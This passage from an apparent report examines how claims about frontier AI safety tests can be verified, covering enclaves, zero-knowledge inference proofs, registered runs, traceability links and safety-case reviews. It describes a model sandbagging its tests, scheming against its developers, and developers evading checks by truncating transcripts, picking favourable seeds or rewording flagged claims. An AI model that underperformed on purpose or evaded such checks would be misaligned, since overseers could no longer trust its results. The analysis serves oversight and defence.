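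OpenMined tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AISI. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing secrets if the protection failed. The 2026 pilot was the first in which both sides used confidential material.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) focuses on contamination, where a model scores well because it has already seen the questions. Google had previously relied on contracts and promises not to log the prompts. The enclave keeps the questions from the developer, which removes both the temptation to train on them and the suspicion that it did.

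The pilot protected the two parties from each other, whereas Tang wants a record that the public can check. Outsiders still learn the pilot's results from AVERI or the Singapore institute. Neither announcement links the tested weights to the model behind Google's public service, and neither gives the cost in time or money. But an enclave runs the model directly, so it avoids the enormous extra computation that mathematical proofs require.

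### Escrow and later release

Escrow would let the public directly check claims that otherwise rest on the enclave and the hash. Tang suggests releasing the model when, for example, public models have overtaken it on every risk the developer tracks, so that publication would add little danger. Anyone could then hash the released file, compare the result with the deployed model's hash, and replay the recorded tests. This would expose a swapped model or an invented transcript without requiring readers to trust the developer, the reviewer or the chip maker.

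However, this check happens only after newer models have replaced the one being checked. Tang's short proposal also doesn't specify who would hold the copy or who would decide that public models had caught up. The holder would be a target for thieves, because the copy would be a complete version of a valuable and possibly dangerous model.

### Proofs of what a model answered

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the model with a certain fingerprint gives a certain output for a certain prompt. Simplified, the method works like this:

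1. The developer rewrites the model as a very long list of calculations with whole numbers.
2. It runs the prompt through the model and commits to all the intermediate values with a hash, so it cannot alter them later.
3. It derives random challenges from that hash. These combine the calculations into a few equations, which would almost certainly fail if any calculation were wrong.
4. It sends the result with a small sample of the committed values, masked so that they reveal nothing about the weights. The checker can verify this without having the model.

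*NanoZK* (2026), a proof system for language models, hides the weights and can also hide the prompt from the checker, but the developer running the model can still read the prompt. An evaluator that wants to keep its questions from the developer therefore still needs an enclave.

Until recently, proofs of this kind were limited to much smaller models. Solberg mentions a 2024 system, zkLLM, that handled models with up to 13 billion parameters (weights) and took up to fifteen minutes per inference. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) offered a different kind of guarantee, partly for speed. Its method was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on a model with 7 billion parameters.

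Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November. With FlashProve, a company commits to a model and then proves that this model produced each response, so a customer could detect whether a routing service had substituted a cheaper model. Anthropic thinks such proofs could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the code is open source. Researchers released two related systems, Sable and FlashProve-Next, in the same month.

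| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters |
| Proving time on one GPU | 1,024-token passages at about 111 tokens per second | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 450 seconds for one proof |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB | 134.8 MiB | 8 MiB |
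| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| What it checks | A whole-number version of the model | A whole-number version of the model | The model as it runs, within a tolerance |

Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary eight-GPU server needs to read the same text. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

That overhead would be impractical for a chat service that had to prove every reply, but a developer runs safety tests only occasionally. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. If M were the size of Qwen2.5-32B and each of the 500 attempts in its March record fit in 4,096 tokens, proving them all would take one GPU about 13 hours and cost about $32.

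Length is the more serious obstacle. Those 4,096 tokens are roughly 3,000 words, and an AI model working through a long hacking exercise with tools may produce many times that. Solberg's longest proof covers 16,384 tokens, and FlashProve's passages are 1,024 tokens long.

FlashProve also checks less than a hacking test needs. By default, each proof covers only the most likely next token after the passage, which is enough for a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. Solberg notes that FlashProve accepts a reply cut short as a valid shorter reply, so a developer could cut M's transcript just before M broke in and use a valid proof to make the attempt look like a failure. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, which matters when testers give M ten attempts at each challenge.

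Sable's proofs cover every generated token, the stopping rule, and the random choices, but they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, and intends the system for open models and for auditors. The checker also sees the prompts, so a developer could not use Sable to prove to the public that it ran a withheld test as described.

Both FlashProve and Sable prove things about a whole-number version of the model, which may not be the version customers use. The most likely next token in Sable's version differed from the standard 16-bit model's in 13.7% of positions, and Sable's version scored 1.4 percentage points lower on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. For FlashProve, the most likely token differed in 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. These losses are small for most purposes, but M passed its test by only three challenges,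 so testing a slightly weaker version could hide a failure. A developer can avoid this problem by serving customers the same whole-number version it tests.

Song tries to prove what ran with FlashProve-Next, which records the model's ordinary calculations and checks a random sample of them. At the default setting, a company could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. This check would catch a company that secretly used a cheaper model for whole replies, but it's much too loose for a hacking test, where changing a few words could turn a successful attack into a failure. Lowering the tolerance to 10% multiplies the number of samples, and roughly the computation required, by 6.6.

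Anthropic used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that FlashProve's method is sound. The software that implements the method has only undergone ordinary testing, so a bug could still cause it to accept a false proof.

### Questions outside the proof

A valid proof that M failed all 160 attempts at the long exercises doesn't show whether the exercises were impossibly hard, so someone still has to judge whether the test measures the danger.

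The hashes can also cover the prompts, tools and settings used for elicitation, so a reviewer who later receives these files can be certain which ones the testers used. But no calculation can show that a better prompt would have failed too. If M deliberately underperforms, an honest developer can produce a valid proof of a misleadingly poor result.

A hacking test also depends on practice computers that respond to the model's commands. Song says FlashProve-Next does not guarantee that outside tools are truthful. If a faulty practice server rejected a correct password, the developer could still prove that M failed. A developer can reduce this risk by running the practice network inside the enclave with the model.

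Finally, the service customers use includes more than the model. FlashProve-Next can cover hidden instructions to the model, but its first version leaves out separate models such as the classifiers that screen conversations. The hash of Claude's weights would have stayed correct throughout the eleven months when Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for contractors.

### Ten runs, one reported

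Suppose the developer runs the 50 discovery challenges ten times on the fifth build, with the same settings each time. M solves 12, 17, 15, 13, 16, 18, 14, 15, 17 and 16. Under the developer's rule, a score of 15 or more would overturn the claim that M is below an apprentice, so seven of the ten runs count against the claim. The developer publishes only the first run, with correct hashes and a valid attestation.

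If a developer runs a withheld test ten times and publishes only one passing run, every check still succeeds. The published score is genuine and comes from the right model and the right test, but the signature doesn't reveal the other nine runs. If each run independently has a 30% chance of passing, at least one of ten will pass about 97% of the time.

The developer could rule this out by committing to every run in advance. Before testing, it publishes a numbered list of ten runs, with hashes of the model, the challenges and the settings for each. It then has to publish ten attested results, and readers would notice if nine were missing. It should also state in advance how it will combine the results, because otherwise it could publish all ten and base its claim on the lowest.

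A developer could still run the test privately many times before publishing any list. With deterministic inference, the same random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices) always gives the same result, so the developer could find a seed that gives 12 and then register it. Sable derives the seed partly from a number that the client supplies. If an evaluator supplied that number after the developer had published its list, the developer could not choose a favorable seed.

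Secret questions, as in the double-blind pilot, are a stronger defence because the developer cannot rehearse them. It could still practise on similar questions and choose the weakest settings it thinks it can justify.

Catching unregistered runs requires a record of computing that the developer does not control. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes devices that capture the traffic between machines. The records go into a commitment first. To keep the work manageable, inspectors then examine only a random sample, on isolated computers. The paper presents zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative to adopt if they mature.

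A simpler scheme could start with the numbered list alone. Someone outside the developer, such as a regulator, would have to keep it, because a developer that kept its own list could abandon one that was going badly and start another.

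## Whether explicit links improve review

Evidence records, outside reviews and signed test results take time that people could otherwise spend looking for dangers. They are worth the effort only if reviewers do better work when a document's claims link to the supporting evidence. The clearest measurements of this come from ordinary software, where many development processes already require such links.

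### Experiments with software developers

A software requirement states what a program must do, and a requirement link connects it to the code that does it. In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, Mäder and Egyed gave 71 people real maintenance tasks from two projects that other teams had written. The participants had links for half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper, so the results reflected problem solving rather than programming skill. With links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

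Someone who takes 24% less time per task and gets 50% more tasks right produces nearly twice as many correct solutions per hour (1.5 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 1.97).

Some of this should carry over to safety documents, because the participants, like outside reviewers, had to navigate someone else's work. Mäder and Egyed explain in *Do Software Engineers Benefit from Source Code Navigation with Traceability?* that programmers without links mostly search the code or browse its folders. Similarly, someone reading Anthropic's 186-page August report has little more than a search box and a contents list.

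The gain in speed would probably be smaller in a safety review, because finding the evidence is a small part of the work. If a reviewer spends 10 hours of a 100-hour review looking for evidence, perfect links would save at most those 10 hours. The gain in accuracy could be larger, if reviewers tend to skip a check when they can't find the evidence for it.

The maintenance tasks also had correct answers, and the people who linked requirements to code had no obvious reason to misdirect readers. A developer with a model to release may have such a reason, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well links work when their author wants to avoid close scrutiny.

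Another experiment tested a judgement closer to the one a safety reviewer makes. Static analysis tools scan code without running it and warn of possible security flaws, many of which turn out to be harmless. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), 24 participants used two versions of a tool that explains these warnings and decided whether each warning was real. They recorded 124 of a possible 240 decisions. Average accuracy was 0.46 with the first version and 0.53 with the second, counting "unsure" as wrong. Eleven people did better with the second version and nine with the first, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.59).

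Participants' accuracy depended much more on which warnings they were given than on which tool they used. They were right 41% of the time on one set of warnings and 64% on the other. A reviewer's success with a safety claim may likewise depend more on how hard the claim is to assess than on how neatly the developer presents its support.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. If each decision were independent, researchers would need about 800 decisions with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 46% to 53%. The experiment also compared only two kinds of explanation, so it does not show how people would have done without an explanation.

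### Incomplete links in real projects

Links can only help reviewers if they exist. In *Traceability gap analysis for assessing the conformance of software traceability*, Rempel, Mäder and colleagues (2015) examined seven safety-critical software systems. Their method works out from a guideline which documents must link to which others, then searches a project's records for missing, redundant or inconsistent links. None of the seven fully conformed to its guidelines.

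Full conformity is a strict test, since a system fails if it is missing one link. The sample is also small. Even if a third of all such systems conformed fully, a random sample of seven would include none of them about 6% of the time.

This result probably applies to AI developers more directly than the gains in speed and accuracy do. The seven projects were in safety-critical fields and had written guidelines. California's law does not require AI developers to link claims to evidence, and they replace their models every few months, so their links are likely to have more gaps than those in the seven projects.

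Software can find many of these gaps with little effort. If every claim had a permanent identifier, a program could list claims without links, links to missing records, and records that refer to an old build. However, Rempel and colleagues needed a guideline to compare the projects against, and a program would have nothing to check if an AI developer promised only "appropriate evidence".

### Do structured safety arguments work?

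NASA sponsored two reports on assurance cases, which include safety cases but also cover other properties such as security. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve examples from a range of fields and reviewed ways of evaluating them. In *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), the same researchers used published literature and interviews with practitioners to examine what it would mean for an assurance case to succeed.

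Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, list seven claims from the second report, including that assurance cases organise information more effectively than conventional methods. Supporters of traceability links make a similar claim. But the literature contained very little systematic measurement, and the interviews recorded people's opinions of their own practice. Habli and his co-authors, who all work on safety cases at York, call the evidence for the value of safety cases "weak".

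In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), seven of nine practitioners said that the clear structure of assurance cases helped developers and assessors communicate, and three said that writing a case made a team think more rigorously about safety. These practitioners know the work well, but they would probably also like a method that gave them unjustified confidence. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) note that many practitioners have adopted assurance cases but are often left asking whether they can be confident in the claims.

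Aviation software has a good safety record without relying on a written argument. In a 2016 talk, Rushby pointed out that the main standard, DO-178C, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software but doesn't document why meeting them makes an aircraft safe. He said it "seems to work" because no aircraft incident had come from a mistake in turning requirements into code, though several had come from faults in the requirements. NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway are more cautious, writing in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether such standards work, or even what "work" would mean.

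A frontier AI developer cannot simply adopt a list like this, because nobody has decades of experience with models like the ones it is releasing. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins expect explicit arguments to be more useful for unfamiliar systems. They outline a study comparing three ways of justifying aircraft software: a safety case in GSN, a detailed table of hazards, and the usual DO-178C documents. Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to gauge how well staff understood how software could cause danger. They would then count safety events caused by software over five years.

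They hypothesize that a more rigorous and clearer argument would make very little difference for wheel-braking software in a piloted aircraft. They suggest that it would reduce the number of safety events for software that steers an unmanned aircraft along the ground. They also think that too much rigour, such as formal mathematical notation, could make the argument harder to discuss. AI models are more like the unmanned aircraft's software, so if these guesses are right, explicit arguments are more useful for AI than for most software.

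The study would be expensive, and AI developers could not copy it because they replace their models long before five years are up and the disasters they worry about are too rare to count. In *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, Graydon (2020) breaks the general claims into smaller hypotheses, each saying that one form of argument gives a particular person more of a particular benefit than an alternative would. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins object that such hypotheses leave out the system and its setting, but only small comparisons of this sort could produce results before the models go out of date.

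Researchers could get quicker results by planting errors. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) tests ways of reviewing software designs with 47 documents from 31 public projects. An AI agent added nine defects to each:

- Three were missing decisions.
- Three conflicted with requirements that appeared only in an earlier conversation.
- Three were visible in the document itself, such as a claim that a program emits ten events beside a list of twelve.

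Every document went through four kinds of review, so the researchers could see which defects each kind caught.

Researchers could test traceability links the same way, by planting errors in safety documents, such as a score copied from the wrong build or a survey question missing the word "modest", and giving half of the reviewers a version with links. If reviewers caught 40% of the errors without links and 60% with them, about 100 planted errors per condition would usually be enough to detect the difference. The conflicts with an earlier conversation resemble evidence that a developer has withheld, because reviewers can't find either by reading the document alone.

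### An outside team reads a safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) shows what reviewers can uncover by following links in a safety case. It examines Google DeepMind's public argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in all.

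Google DeepMind's argument has two parts. It first claims that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, a grasp of its own circumstances. It then claims, based on tests, that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. The reviewers praised the company for being unusually explicit about this structure.

Because Google DeepMind had named its support, the reviewers could check it. They found two important premises with much less support than their labels suggested:

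- Google DeepMind cited "expert consensus", in the form of two publications, for the premise that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. The reviewers concluded that the publications showed at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.
- It cited "threat modelling and examples" for the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found no worked examples or formal threat modelling. The closest thing was a short paragraph saying that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled saboteurs.

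The reviewers found counterexamples to the second premise. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made a mistake, without any stealth, and the ordinary checks failed to stop it.

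These two failures do not show how often pointers in safety documents mislead, because the reviewers concentrated on the premises the argument needed most, and other premises may have had better support. Estimating a rate would require checking a random sample of pointers.

The review also does not show how much the structure helped, because no second team read an unstructured version. METR's reviews, which led Anthropic to correct several statements, had no such comparison either. Before the structured analysis began, the six reviewers each read the case alone and wrote down their doubts. Together, their notes already contained many of the problems that the team later developed in detail. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety work noticed more.

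The structured analysis also missed several significant doubts, which the team found when it went back to the first notes. One was that the case addressed whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to. Another was that a model would not need stealth if nobody was monitoring it effectively. Reviewers who write down their doubts before studying the chain should therefore return to them at the end.

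Two members of the team also weighed the evidence with the formal approach from Assurance 2.0. They found that this helped them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its output was not directly useful. Overall, the team judged that Google DeepMind's stealth tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim the argument needed, that the model lacked this ability in real use.

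### Having a language model open the links

Few reviewers have four months to spare, so language models are an obvious candidate for the routine checking. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes how models can review assurance cases written in GSN. The researchers converted the diagrams into structured prose, which models can process more effectively, and took their review criteria from the GSN standard. The reviewing model looks for circular arguments, incomplete or ambiguous parts, and defeaters that would make the argument insufficient.

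These are checks on the argument itself. A model could approve the form of Google DeepMind's case without noticing that the two publications cited for a premise support only a weaker claim. To catch that, the model needs to compare the claim with the text of the cited source. The source may not contain the stated result, or it may report the result for a different model version or group of people, or with a qualification that the claim leaves out.

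An imperfect checker can still save work. Suppose a safety document has 200 links, of which 20 lead to evidence that does not support the claim. A model catches 90% of the bad links and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. It flags 18 bad links and 18 good ones, so a person has to examine 36 links instead of 200. Two bad links remain among the 164 that the model passed.

If one of those two supports the main conclusion, the saving was not worth it. The reviewer should therefore personally open every link the main conclusion depends on and leave the rest to the model. Planting a few known errors in each document would also help test the model, because a checker that does well on scientific papers may do worse on a table of hacking results.

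Developers can use the same checker before they publish, which is mostly good because it removes honest mistakes such as a wrong number or an outdated build. But a developer that rewords each flagged claim until the warning disappears will sometimes find a wording that passes the check without being any better supported. It would help if outside reviewers used a different model from the developer's and kept its instructions private.

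Redacted evidence is harder to check this way, because the reviewer's model needs to read it. The developer could let the model run in a sealed enclave and release only the list of flagged links. That would protect the documents, but public readers would still have to trust whoever chose the model and decided what to do about the flags.

Even a very good checker compares a claim only with the evidence its author chose to attach.

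### Arguing for safety or collecting evidence

In *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases* (2025), published on Redwood Research's blog, Ryan Greenblatt argues that researchers who have to explain why a model is safe will reason worse about whether it is. He thinks the pressure on their reasoning is greater because a company would very likely go ahead even if its researchers could not make a good case, and would want the case to make the company look as good as possible.

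Greenblatt would rather have companies publish all the significant evidence about current and near-future risk. Each report would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff and risks that the evidence cannot rule out, and people without a financial interest in the company would review it. It would give the strongest arguments on both sides, but would not need to include a specific claim about how high the risk was. Greenblatt admits that a company could still play down its problems in such a report.

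The most serious objection, which Greenblatt himself discusses, is that this shifts the burden of proof from developers to critics. If critics must show that a model is dangerous, a lack of evidence becomes a reason to continue rather than to stop, and the developer can choose not to look for any. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on developers, but he expects that in practice they would write bad safety cases, and that pointing out the poor arguments would not be enough to make anyone stop them.

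This is a prediction about politics, and it could change. If a regulator could refuse a release, a badly argued case would have much worse consequences for the company. Greenblatt also allows for a safety case, which he would include in the wider report for others to criticise.

His criticism applies to Anthropic's risk reports despite their name, because Anthropic organises them around claims that the risk is low. It applies less to traceability links, because the report he wants would need evidence records just as much and could link each incident or test to every question it bears on. Readers could then start from an incident and see which conclusions it weakens, whereas a safety case usually lets them go only from a conclusion to the evidence supporting it.

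### Confirmation bias and paper safety

Safety engineers have argued about the same problem for years. Nancy Leveson, a critic of safety cases, has suggested that they can do harm even if they cost nothing, because authors who set out to support a conclusion tend to find support for it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections of this type as resting on false premises, but they consider confirmation bias a credible concern.

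*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of papers for safety arguments and frequently found partial cases that mentioned no defeaters. Some authors may have left doubts out to save space.

An honest author can mislead readers without hiding anything by stopping the search for evidence too early. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model cannot help an amateur hacker, and stops testing after three reassuring results. Every link leads to a real result from the right version of the model. A fourth test might have contradicted the claim, but nobody ran it, so reviewers have no record to request.

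The Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 had a safety case that contractors prepared in 2004 and 2005. The safety case missed obvious risks. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the review of the crash, said in a speech that it had produced a large amount of paper declaring the aircraft safe "when manifestly it was not". He called the result a culture of "paper safety" and listed failings including excessive length, obscure language, prior assumptions of safety and too little input from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. His review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

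More links would not have fixed most of these failings and could have made the paper more persuasive despite them. Google DeepMind's label "threat modelling and examples" had a similar but smaller effect, because a reader who did not follow it would have thought the premise was better supported than it was. Hawkins therefore expects better processes to improve safety cases more than new notations or tools would.

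### Starting with the hazards

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has described safety cases done badly. In their view, a safety case should gather evidence about risk throughout development, which is close to what he wants. Engineers first identify hazards, which are potential sources of harm. They estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be, remove the hazard if they can, reduce the risk if they can't, and record what remains. They put the results into an argument only after these steps.

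Aircraft makers test whether an engine survives a bird strike, but their safety case also rests on the decisions that made the engine strong. Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case written shortly before deployment amounts to saying that nobody found a problem. Habli, one of the three, had earlier rejected the idea that safety cases are only produced at the end of development, but his later paper with Feakins suggests that the idea is largely true for frontier AI.

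The Nimrod case gives this reply some support, since contractors wrote the case decades after the aircraft was designed, and Haddon-Cave's list of failings includes "archaeological documentary exercises". The review of Google DeepMind's case also gives it some support. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues began from possible harms and traced how a model used inside Google could cause them. They concluded that ordinary unreliability could do severe damage without any scheming, a possibility that a case built around stealth and situational awareness largely omits.

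But these reviewers were outsiders who had set out to show that the system was unsafe, so their success does not mean that a company's own staff would search its product as hard. The reply does not answer Greenblatt's point about incentives, because a developer that would release the model regardless has the same reason to understate a hazard at the start of development as at the end.

The example that Feakins and colleagues give has the same weakness. At the top of their diagram is the goal that the AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", so the author is still arguing for safety. Their treatment of dangerous biological knowledge runs as follows:

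1. The training data includes some dangerous material, and there is too much data to remove all of it.
2. The developer trains the model with human feedback to refuse harmful requests, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.
3. The developer adds a further training method to reduce the remaining risk.
4. The "risk owner" may then accept a side effect of the training, such as a model that flatters its users more.

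This clear record of decisions would help a reviewer. However, nothing in it would lead the developer to abandon the model, and the risk owner may be the same company that wants to sell the model. Feakins and colleagues recognise that it is unclear which hazards a frontier developer should list, and that somebody has to decide. If the developer decides alone, bias can affect its choice of hazards as well as its argument.

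A safety case that engineers maintain for the life of a system can also become paperwork. Offshore oil and gas installations have needed safety cases for decades. According to Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation*, these now run to 400 to 800 pages, and very few of the workers they protect will read one.

Feakins and colleagues also report no measurements. Their case study shows what an argument could look like, using evidence from published research on AI in general rather than tests on one developer's system. The reply is plausible, and starting with hazards is probably better than starting with a conclusion. But nobody has shown how much better, and it doesn't change the developer's incentives.

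Outsiders can compensate for some of that by writing the opposing argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote three "counter-cases", each a structured argument that Google DeepMind's evidence was not good enough. In one, they criticize the reliance on human oversight, arguing that AI systems may produce more output than people can review and that tired reviewers tend to trust it. A counter-case can also have traceability links, so the developer can check the critics' evidence.

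Reviewers can also look for signs that a developer started with the hazards. For M, they could ask for the hazard list from before training, with a hash published at the time to confirm its date. Suppose the list includes the danger that M could help amateurs find software weaknesses, and a later entry records that staff therefore removed a collection of attack code from the training data. That entry shows that the analysis changed a decision while the developer still had a choice. If the list instead has 40 hazards, all dated the week before release and all marked "acceptable", the reviewer is probably looking at paper safety, however good the links are.
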